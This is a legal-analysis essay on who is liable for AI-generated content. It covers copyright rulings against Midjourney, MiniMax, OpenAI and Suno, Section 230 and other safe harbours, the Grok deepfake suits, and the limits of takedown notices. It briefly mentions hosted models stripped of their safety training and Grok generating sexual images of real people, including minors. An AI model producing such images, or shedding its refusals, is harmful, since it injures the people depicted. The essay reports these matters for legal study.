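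Testing what a model can do is more useful when the host runs the model than when it only stores it. If a photo editor fails the test, the host can require a filter and leave the rest of the editor working, whether or not the author meant harm. Deleting a stored model also removes its lawful uses, so a host should need evidence of a harmful purpose before doing that. Neither approach fully solves the problem for sexual images of children, because a host that tests for them faces the same criminal law as a provider.

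### Removing lawful research

A host under a legal duty, like an internet provider that fears ruinous damages, would have a reason to delete anything doubtful, including work by researchers who study how safeguards fail. The Hangzhou court had a similar concern when it refused to order the deletion of everything related to Ultraman, because people could lawfully use the character for learning, research and personal enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*.

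Language models stripped of their safety training raise the same problem. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged this way in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In October the company removed one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but left similar models online without explaining the difference. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how to remove a model's refusals, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

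Inconsistent removals harm researchers as well as victims because nobody can tell what the rule is. A law could reduce the problem by covering only models designed or promoted for prohibited content, requiring hosts to give reasons and hear appeals, and protecting hosts that make reasonable mistakes. A host could also keep a disputed model available to researchers who identify themselves and explain their work. Even this limited access would be hard to justify for an adapter that generates nude images of a particular classmate, unless she consented to it.

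## Is a company whose model produces the content only a tool supplier?

Sony could say that users of its video recorders made the copies and broadcasters supplied the films. An AI company has a weaker argument when a user types a superhero's name and the company's own model supplies the costume, face and background. Whether the company is only a toolmaker in that case depends on whether it copied something itself or only sold a tool to the person who did.

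People who regard a model as a tool compare it with a video recorder or a photocopier. It does nothing until a person instructs it, and that person decides what to ask for and what to do with the result. If the comparison is right, the user makes the content, much as the photographer makes a photograph and the camera company does not. The company should then be held responsible only if it encouraged the wrongdoing.

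The rival comparison is with an illustrator who works on commission. An illustrator who draws Batman for a customer's T-shirt has copied the character, and the customer's request is no defence. By this comparison, the company makes the picture and is liable whatever it intended. The customer may be liable too.

Neither comparison fits very well. A video recorder is sold with no films in it, whereas the makers of an image model have trained it on an enormous number of pictures, probably including many of Batman. An illustrator knows who Batman is and can turn the job down, but nobody at an AI company normally looks at a request before the model produces the picture.

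### Copying and helping someone else to copy

Under American copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work without permission, or a defence such as fair use, is liable for direct infringement. This applies even if they did it by accident, although an innocent mistake can reduce the damages. The tests in *Sony* and *Cox* limit liability for other people's copying, so they don't help a company that did the copying itself, however many lawful uses its product has.

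In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises AI companies, expects the ruling to protect developers when users generate the infringing outputs and the claimant alleges secondary liability. The developer still has to persuade a court that users are doing the copying.

A copyright case that didn't involve AI shows how much can depend on whether a company does the copying itself. Companies that own 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, sued Meta for direct and secondary infringement. The court dismissed all the secondary claims but let the direct claim continue because the owners had plausibly alleged that Meta itself copied the songs into its platforms' music libraries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

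Deciding who makes the copy also affects whose purpose counts for fair use. A student who photocopies a chapter for private study may have a good fair use defence. But in 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop in Michigan rely on its student customers' purposes when it sold them course packs. If an AI company makes the copy, it may similarly be unable to rely on a user's plan to write a parody.

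If the user makes the copy, the claimant must prove that some user infringed, which is hard when only the company has the records. Publishers suing the AI company Cohere relied on 75 examples that their own investigators had obtained, 50 of which reproduced news articles word for word. In November 2025 Judge McMahon accepted these as enough at an early stage of the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* argues that such examples should count for much less at trial if investigators needed special techniques that broke the terms of use. That seems right, because the fact that an expert can extract an article is poor evidence that ordinary customers do.

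### The requirement of volitional conduct

Strict liability would be harsh on an online service whose computers copy whatever customers send. American courts have therefore required "volitional conduct" for direct copyright infringement since the 1990s. The phrase is misleading, because the requirement is mostly about who caused the copy, and a defendant can meet it without wanting to infringe.

In the *Netcom* case of 1995, a critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and Netcom's computers had automatically copied them. A federal judge held that direct copyright infringement requires some element of volition or causation, which is missing when another person merely uses the company's system to make a copy. In 2008 an appeals court applied the same idea to Cablevision, whose customers could record television programmes on the company's computers instead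 of on a box at home. The court held that the customer made the recording, and it distinguished between asking an employee to operate a copier and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

Taken literally, that contrast would clear every AI company, since a model also responds automatically, but it would also clear a website that streams pirated films when viewers click on them. Justice Scalia suggested a better line in a 2014 dissent in *Aereo*, a case about watching broadcast television over the internet. He wrote that a copy shop is not directly liable for its customers' copies because the customers choose the content, whereas a video-on-demand service, though just as automatic, chooses the content itself. The majority held Aereo liable because it closely resembled a cable company, so Scalia's test isn't binding, but lower courts have continued to require volition.

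The appeals court that covers California, where film studios have sued two AI companies, uses a similar test. In a 2019 case about photographs on the property site Zillow, it looked for evidence that Zillow had exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

An AI company can argue that it did none of these things for any particular picture, because it collected its training images in bulk and the user's request triggered the copying. A studio can reply that the company chose what to collect, trained the model to produce similar things, and runs the system that determines how the picture looks. Collecting a billion pictures is less deliberate than choosing one film for a catalogue, but it involves the company in the content much more than selling blank tapes would. The studio's argument seems stronger when the protected material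 came from the model's training, though no American appeals court appears to have decided the point.

### AI companies' cases since *Cox*

The New York Times and the Daily News gave up their claim over copying by ChatGPT's users, then asked to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. Judge Stein refused in August 2026 because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports. That reason is procedural, so the ruling doesn't show whether the new theories could have survived *Cox*. The publisher Ziff Davis also gave up its contributory claims, but the judge left it free to refile those about newer models such as GPT-5.

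OpenAI still faces legal action over copying it may have done itself. In 2025 Judge Stein let authors go ahead with a claim that ChatGPT's plot summaries infringed the copyright in their books.

Music publishers brought both kinds of claim against Anthropic over song lyrics in answers from its chatbot, Claude. According to BakerHostetler, the court refused to dismiss the claims for contributory and vicarious infringement. But the court ruled before *Cox*, and a contributory claim based on what Anthropic knew about its users would now be very hard to win.

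Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued Midjourney, which sells an image generator by subscription. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject their contributory infringement claim, arguing that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). In its last filing, on 25 August, Midjourney said that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties and had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)).

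The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Winning it would not free Midjourney from the direct claim, and the parties are still gathering evidence for that claim. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. This data could matter a great deal to the question of volition, because if Midjourney deliberately gathered film stills of particular characters, it would struggle to argue that only the users selected anything.

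The same studios have done better so far against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' superheroes in the advertisements. Its affiliate Nanonoble argued that there was no direct infringement and, under *Cox*, no contributory infringement. On 22 May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld let both claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that sample pictures made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images, and that the advertising was enough for a claim of inducement. The studios also pointed out that the outputs often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

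This early ruling took the studios' account as true, so MiniMax can still contest who did the copying. The part about advertising is probably safer but less useful, because a competitor could offer a model that draws the same superheroes, keep them out of its advertisements and largely avoid contributory liability. A rule about who makes the copy would treat the two companies alike.

### The whole product or one component

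Where liability is secondary, a court must define the "product" before it can ask whether the product has substantial lawful uses. The claim against NVIDIA has survived so far because the writers suing the company targeted a few scripts rather than the whole NeMo toolkit, but the ruling was limited. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that the writers still have to show that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind and that the dataset contained their works.

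Courts faced this problem earlier in patent law, from which the Supreme Court borrowed the *Sony* rule. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), a case about optical disc drives, an appeals court held that a company can't escape liability for an infringing component by building it into a larger product with other, separable features. Otherwise, a seller could avoid liability for almost any infringing device by adding a separate feature, such as a calculator.

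The opposite mistake is to treat each use of a product as a component. Recording Disney films without Disney's permission was one use of the Betamax, and if the Court had judged that use separately, it might have decided *Sony* differently. A sensible test would be whether the company made the disputed part separately and could remove it without damaging the rest.

By that test, a general-purpose model's ability to draw Batman is not a component, because it depends on weights the model also uses to draw other men in capes, and nobody can remove it and sell it separately. But an adapter for Batman is a separate file, and so is a template that an application builder has filled in with the character's name and costume. A rule based on components would therefore mostly not cover the model provider, but it would cover the people who make and distribute add-ons.

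### Munich and London on copies inside a model

*Cox* doesn't bind European courts, and they have considered whether a model's weights already contain copies of protected works. If the weights do, the argument about users could matter less. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, has won two cases on this question in Munich. The picture agency Getty Images lost on the same question in London.

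| Case | Works | Does the model contain copies? | Who is responsible for the output? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, November 2025 | Lyrics of nine German songs | Yes | OpenAI | Pending in August 2026 |
| GEMA v. Suno, July 2026 | Music of six songs | Yes | Suno | Judgment not final |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, November 2025 | Photographs | No | Stability AI for watermarks, under trademark law; no ruling under copyright | Getty has permission to appeal |

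OpenAI made the tool argument to the Munich court, saying that the user makes the output because ChatGPT produces text only in response to prompts, according to a German-language summary by PwC. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court disagreed because simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and was responsible for the models' architecture. The court also held that lyrics a model can reproduce are copies stored in the model, and it ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The case was still under appeal on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

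The case against Suno, a music generator, is a harder test because GEMA's staff put much more into the prompts. They entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, and repeated the prompt until Suno produced a recognisable version. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 identical prompts and "Big in Japan" took 124, but the other four songs took between 4 and 14. Suno argued that this elaborate prompting made GEMA responsible for the result. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the court replied that the prompts were simple and open-ended, and that the model's design and memorised training data had determined the output.

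The court's answer is convincing about where the music came from, because GEMA was suing over the compositions and its prompts gave no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The prompts are weaker evidence about ordinary use, since few people would enter the same one 176 times. The court still saw a significant effect on the market, because the service had 2.21 million visitors in a single month of 2024. The difficulty of reproducing a song counted against GEMA on one point. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* explains that under German law, making a work available to the public means that people can get it when they choose, and a listener who may need 176 attempts can't. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

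The Munich court compared the model's weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also throw away detail and store numbers rather than sounds or pictures, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy. The High Court in London, by contrast, found that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. Getty had already dropped its main copyright claims over training and outputs. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into Britain, and the judge held that it wasn't.

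The Munich and London courts may disagree less than the Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests. The article, published by a branch of the British journalists' union, says that the Munich court directly contradicted the London one. But the Munich judges had evidence that particular models had reproduced particular songs, while Getty was no longer asking the London court to rule on copyright in any output. A model can memorise a few famous songs and retain no usable copy of most other works, and the Munich judges accepted that "not all models memorize their training data". The courts do still seem to differ on what kind of storage the law should count as a copy. PPC Land reports that no appeal court in either country had settled the matter by August 2026.

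The London judge's view of outputs was closer to the Munich court's than the headline result suggests. She found limited trademark infringement because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks, and she held Stability AI, rather than the people who typed the prompts, responsible for them.

The ruling on weights matters most for open-weight models. If a model contains no copies, the provider that publishes it is in much the same position as Sony, because it takes no part in making any picture. If the Munich court is right and the model does contain copies, the provider is distributing copies along with the tool, and everyone who stores the weights also stores copies, including hosts, application builders and people who download the model at home. The court also held that Suno communicated the songs to the public simply by providing the model, and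 that reasoning could apply to a provider that publishes weights and never runs the model for anyone. Any duty would be hard to comply with, because nobody has a complete list of what a large model has memorised.

### Three requests

A useful way to test both comparisons is to ask who supplied the protected part of the output.

Suppose a user pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot and asks for a clean copy with the spelling corrected. Every protected sentence in the model's output came from the user. This is very close to photocopying, so the company should be treated as a tool supplier even though its computers produced the text. In the United States, *Cox* would then normally protect it. The result is the same under the Munich reasoning, because the prompt determines the output. The result would be different if the user pasted in only the opening paragraph and the model supplied the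 rest from its training.

A user who asks for a picture of a named character chooses the character, and may also be an infringer, but supplies only the name. Similarly, the user of a video-on-demand service picks a film by its title, and that doesn't make the service a mere tool supplier. The company should therefore count as a direct copier if its model learned the character's appearance in training, but not if users supplied it. The Chinese courts in the Ultraman cases drew roughly this line. They found direct liability where a website drew the character on request, and only secondary liability where users had uploaded the pictures and trained the adapter.

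Strict liability makes no allowance for what a provider can't see, so a provider might refuse every request for a character, including a parodist's lawful one. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving providers a defence if they took reasonable precautions, as Britain has done for undressing tools.

The comparison to a tool is weakest when the user's request is neutral. In its complaint against Midjourney, Warner Bros. alleges that a prompt for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Warner Bros. characters, although the prompt named none of them. A user who didn't recognize the characters would not know that the picture was a copy. American law might still treat that user as an infringer, because liability is strict, but it would be very odd to make an innocent user the main wrongdoer and ask only whether the company had encouraged the infringement. The company chose the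 training data and can test what generic prompts produce.

The same reasoning applies outside copyright. In May 2026 the Munich court held Google directly liable for defamatory statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. A user who looks up a business and reads a false accusation did not supply any of that accusation.

The man with the photograph of his clothed colleague supplies her face and the intention, so he is plainly guilty. But the photograph doesn't show her naked, so the model has to invent the body. A company that compares its product to a photocopier is therefore wrong about the part of the image that makes it unlawful.

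### What ruling would settle the matter

In the United States, an appeals court, or eventually the Supreme Court, would have to settle whether a company engages in volitional conduct when it runs its own model and the model produces protected material that the user did not supply. The cases against Midjourney and MiniMax could both lead to such a ruling, but Midjourney's pending motion can't, because it concerns only contributory infringement. A good test case would include neutral prompts as well as prompts that name a character, and evidence of what real users received. If the ruling relied entirely on prompts by the studios' lawyers, the companies could still argue that nobody else gets such results.

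The European Union may have an answer sooner. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot that allegedly reproduced its news articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider is the one making a reproduction when a user's instruction matches or refers to an article's text and the chatbot then displays that text. According to the EU court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the case concerns "a text partially identical" to the publisher's.

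On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose an answer to the judges, advised that a chatbot's retrieval and reuse of news articles can infringe publishers' rights. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, identifies two cases: when the answer lets readers skip the article, and when the system gets past a paywall to fetch it. This suggests that Szpunar does not see the provider as a bystander to its users' conduct. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

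Even a clear judgment against Google might not decide the harder cases, in which a model produces something from its weights, such as a drawing of a superhero, without looking anything up. Gemini looks up articles on the web while it prepares an answer, so Google's own system finds and copies a particular text. Szpunar also advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discusses the trained model anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges take his advice, the courts hearing the appeals in Munich and London will probably have to decide whether a model's weights contain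 copies before the EU's highest court does.

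## Do platform safe harbours cover generated output and hosted models?

If a court rejects a company's argument that its model is only a tool, a safe harbour may still protect the company. Safe harbours shield online services from liability for what other people put on them, often with conditions. The most important ones for AI companies are section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996), section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998), and Articles 6 and 8 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022). All of them predate ChatGPT, and their drafters were thinking of posts, songs and videos that users upload. A model file that somebody uploads to Hugging Face is fairly similar to those, unlike a picture that a company's own model generates.

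### What services get and what they owe

Section 230 grew out of a defamation case. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which didn't review posts, had escaped liability in 1991. Congress didn't want to penalise services for removing offensive material, so it barred courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This immunity doesn't depend on specific duties, and a site can usually keep it even if it ignores a complaint.

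Section 230 doesn't affect intellectual property law, and two years later Congress set stricter conditions for protection from copyright claims. Under section 512, a service that stores material for users owes no damages for infringing uploads if it names an agent to receive complaints, removes material promptly after a valid notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. It must also act on infringement it discovers itself, and it can't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It doesn't have to search for infringement. Services still need this defence against claims of direct or vicarious infringement, despite what the record companies feared in *Cox*.

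Article 6 of the Digital Services Act similarly protects hosts from liability for nearly every kind of illegal content that users store with them, as long as the host doesn't know the content is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. Article 8 bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store, but a court can still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement.

The most likely results for AI are these:

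| Safe harbour | Picture from the company's own model | Model file uploaded by a user |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | No immunity if the model supplies the unlawful part | Immunity, usually even after a complaint |
| Section 512 | No protection for generating it, but possibly for storing a copy that a user posts | Protection if the host meets the conditions |
| Articles 6 and 8 | No protection, because the user didn't provide the picture | Protection until the host knows the file is illegal |

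### Who provides a generated picture?

Section 230 applies only to "information provided by another information content provider". Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that the statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore provide the same information, and a company responsible for part of it can't treat it as entirely someone else's.

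Read literally, "in part" would deny immunity to a website that fixes a typo in a reader's comment. The federal appeals court that covers California therefore asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. It set out this test in 2008 in a case against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site accused of housing discrimination. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched them by their answers. The court refused immunity for this part of the site but granted it for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. It also gave the example of an editor who creates a libel by deleting only the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork.

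By this test, a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a defamatory letter contributes nothing unlawful, but one that invents a criminal conviction when somebody asks about a neighbour supplies the whole libel. In the case of the undressed colleague, the model supplies the naked body, which is the unlawful part. The man and the company are therefore both providers of the image, so Section 230 shouldn't protect the company.

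An application builder has a somewhat better argument. If a photo editor sends requests to OpenAI and displays whatever comes back, the builder can say that another company, OpenAI, provided the picture. The builder could then be immune while the provider isn't, which would be odd because the builder knows its customers better. The argument would fail for an app with an "undress" button, because the builder itself has contributed to what makes the picture unlawful. It might succeed for a general editor that passes requests on unchanged. No court seems to have decided this question.

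### The case for immunity

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't protect AI output, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Ron Wyden, the law's other co-author and now a senator, has taken the same view. Justice Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that chatbots would fall outside it, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. He contrasted a program that picks or sorts other people's content with one that writes a poem.

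None of this binds a court. Legislators' later opinions are weak evidence of what a statute means, and the Supreme Court decided the 2023 case without interpreting Section 230. The statute's words "in whole or in part" are a better reason to deny immunity.

Supporters of immunity can argue that a model only remixes information that other people provided. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail whenever the claimant can prove that the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered. The remix argument is much stronger when the model repeats a source closely. If a chatbot quotes a web page that falsely calls a dentist a fraud, the falsehood came from the page.

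Another argument is that the user may be the real author, especially if they worked hard to defeat the model's safeguards. Jess Miers, a law professor, told Reason that it's hard to justify holding companies liable when they have "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". That seems fair, but it supports a defence for companies that take care, not Section 230 immunity, which would also protect a company with no safeguards. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts could treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. The material-contribution test already allows for two creators, but it provides no rule for dividing damages between them.

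Supporters also value immunity because it can end a case before the expensive stages of a lawsuit, which might bankrupt a small builder even if it would eventually win. This is a good reason to have cheap, early ways to dismiss weak claims, but a less persuasive reason to dismiss strong ones.

### What courts have ruled

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led people to investment groups on WhatsApp, and they lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The victims said that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and pictures around an advertiser's message.

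On 24 March 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the false promises without the fraudsters' instructions, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) thinks one could read the ruling to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies from a user or an index, but not new text.

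The same judge reached the opposite result that day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the victims said only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The fraudsters had made the content themselves, and the judge regarded Meta's tools for distributing it as neutral. Comparing the rulings is useful because the fraud, the defendant and the judge were the same, and only Meta's part in writing the advertisements differed.

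*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that the court took the victims' account as true and made no findings of fact. Meta also argued that if it had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Judge Seeborg agreed in June and dismissed the case. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. A woman suing over a fake nude wouldn't face this obstacle, because her complaint has nothing to do with buying shares.

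Judge Pitts of the same federal court had let a similar claim go ahead in *Forrest v. Meta* in 2024. The claimant said that Meta's tools combined advertisers' pictures, video and text and used generative AI to improve the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. But using AI doesn't in itself remove a platform's immunity. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, also from 2024, the court held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts.

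According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), courts have yet to settle whether Section 230 covers generative products. The law firm advises platforms to avoid prompts and defaults that steer outputs according to their content. A company that followed this advice too closely might leave out instructions that make its model safer. It shouldn't need to, because Section 230 separately protects good-faith efforts to block objectionable material, and instructing a model not to draw nudes of real people hardly contributes to the creation of such images.

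AI companies have often preferred defences other than safe harbours. When a mother sued Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, they argued partly that the constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia the same month on ordinary principles of fault and damages. The court relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In July 2026 a judge heard the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over statements by Google's AI but avoided the new legal questions the suit raised, Claims Journal (2026) reports.

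These cases show that AI companies can win without immunity, but not how a court would have ruled on Section 230. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for an early dismissal.

An appeals court has now made those early refusals matter more. In August, a three-judge panel held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta couldn't immediately appeal rulings that denied it Section 230 immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services of all sizes will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. The objection is reasonable where a service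 only hosted a user's words. The ruling also means that AI companies in California could wait years for a definite answer from an appeals court.

### The suits against xAI

The Grok cases could provide a more direct test than *Bouck*, because they concern pictures the model itself produced. Ashley St. Clair, whose images Grok altered, sued xAI in January 2026, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas. According to The Verge, she claims in her complaint that whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation" and that Grok's design is unreasonably dangerous. Lawyers often allege product defects to avoid Section 230, since a claim about bad design doesn't necessarily treat the company as a publisher.

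Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in a California federal court in March, saying that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, called the suit a possible test of Section 230. By August, five children were suing xAI in a class action in California and two families had sued in Arkansas, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from these and other claims.

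Another proposed class action in California shows why generating and publishing need separate treatment. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes its four plaintiffs. Three had posted photographs on X in the first days of January, and Grok posted altered versions publicly. The fourth says that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim is entirely about generating them, not hosting them.

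xAI asked to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Judge Pitts, who decided *Forrest*, refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. No court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 protects xAI from any of these claims.

The company's best argument probably concerns X's role in displaying the pictures. Users uploaded the original photographs, and X is immune for hosting them. But Lawfare notes that an appeals court in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* required judges to apply the statute separately to each claim and each piece of information. On that basis, Lawfare says Grok's answers about whether a video is genuine may count as xAI's own information, even if a user posted the video. This reasoning applies more easily to an altered photograph, because the victim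 is suing over the alteration.

X has used Section 230 more conventionally, to defend itself as a host of other people's videos. In April 2025 it challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, arguing partly that Section 230 overrides the law, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). FindLaw reports that a judge ruled in December that X lacked standing to bring this part of its challenge before anyone had enforced the law. X's Section 230 argument would be harder to make about videos from Grok.

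*Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states' suits concern Grok's "spicy mode". Both states also have to overcome Section 230, because it limits state laws. Virginia's claim that the company misrepresented its safeguards should be fairly safe from a Section 230 defence, since the company made those statements itself.

Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing immunity for claims where the service's conduct involved using or providing generative AI. The bill never became law. Its wording was probably too broad, because a forum might have lost protection for a user's libel by using AI to summarise the discussion. A narrower bill could remove immunity only for content that the company's model created.

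The White House's framework for a national AI law recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. The institute points out that this leaves open when a duty to design a model safely becomes liability for what a user did. If Congress adopted the phrase without settling this, companies would probably argue that every prohibited picture their models produce results from a user's unlawful use.

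### Model files that users upload

Section 230 is a much better fit for a site that stores other people's models, because the uploader made the adapter, chose its name and wrote its description. On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims against Google by customers who had lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its app store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The customers said that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe, and the judge gave them a chance to amend their claims. A host like Civitai also distributes files that other people made, so it could expect similar treatment.

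Courts disagree about whether a site is immune when it recommends files as well as storing them. An appeals court in New York protected Facebook's recommendations in 2019 because Facebook hadn't created the recommended content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia treated an algorithm's choice of videos for a child as TikTok's own expression and denied immunity. A host whose homepage features an adapter for generating an actress's likeness would therefore have a stronger claim to immunity in New York than in Philadelphia.

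The same is true of some claims about a person's likeness. The appeals court in California has held that the exception for intellectual property covers only federal law, while the one in Philadelphia has held that it includes state rights over the commercial use of one's image. An actress might be able to sue a host over an adapter that reproduces her likeness in Pennsylvania but not in California. A woman whose face has no commercial value would find it harder to sue on this basis in either state.

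In copyright law, the uploader of an infringing adapter resembles the uploader of a pirated song, and the host must respond in the same way to keep its protection under section 512. That protection is less certain if the host's staff select what appears. In a 2017 case about celebrity photographs on LiveJournal, an appeals court held that posts might not count as stored at a user's direction if moderators acting for the company had reviewed and published them. This gives a cautious host a reason to review uploads less closely, which works against the aim of stopping prohibited content.

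European law has a similar problem, but Article 7 of the Digital Services Act reduces it by ensuring that hosts don't lose protection merely for voluntarily investigating illegal content. The EU's highest court has held that a site can lose protection by playing an active role. In 2011 it gave the example of eBay helping sellers present or promote their offers, but in 2021 it ruled that YouTube's automatic recommendations weren't enough. A page of hand-picked celebrity adapters would be closer to the eBay example.

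### Why removing a file doesn't stop a model

All notice systems assume that the person complaining can identify where the material is. A copyright notice must identify the protected work and give the location of the infringing copy. A notice under the Digital Services Act needs an exact location, such as a web address. An adapter has an address, so a studio can report one that draws its superhero and the host can delete it.

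A takedown notice can't identify a picture that a model hasn't generated yet. If a woman reports one fake nude and the company deletes it, the model can make another with a different pose or background, and she has to find that one and complain again. The only useful remedy is to change the model or filter the requests it receives, as the Guangzhou court ordered in the Ultraman case. A notice could still be valuable if it told the operator to stop generating pictures of a particular person, but none of these safe harbours requires the operator to treat a notice that way.

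Deleting a general-purpose model would stop the host from supplying it, but would also take it away from lawful users. For adapters, deletion may come too late. If 300 people download an adapter before the host removes it, and each later makes 20 pictures, the host can do nothing about those 6,000 pictures. One of them may also train the adapter a little further and upload it again. The new file will have a different digital fingerprint, so a filter that looks for exact copies will miss it.

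The speed of generation makes this worse. According to testimony quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General, Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute during the surge. At that rate, if a platform took 48 hours to remove one reported image, its model would produce more than 540,000 others in that time.

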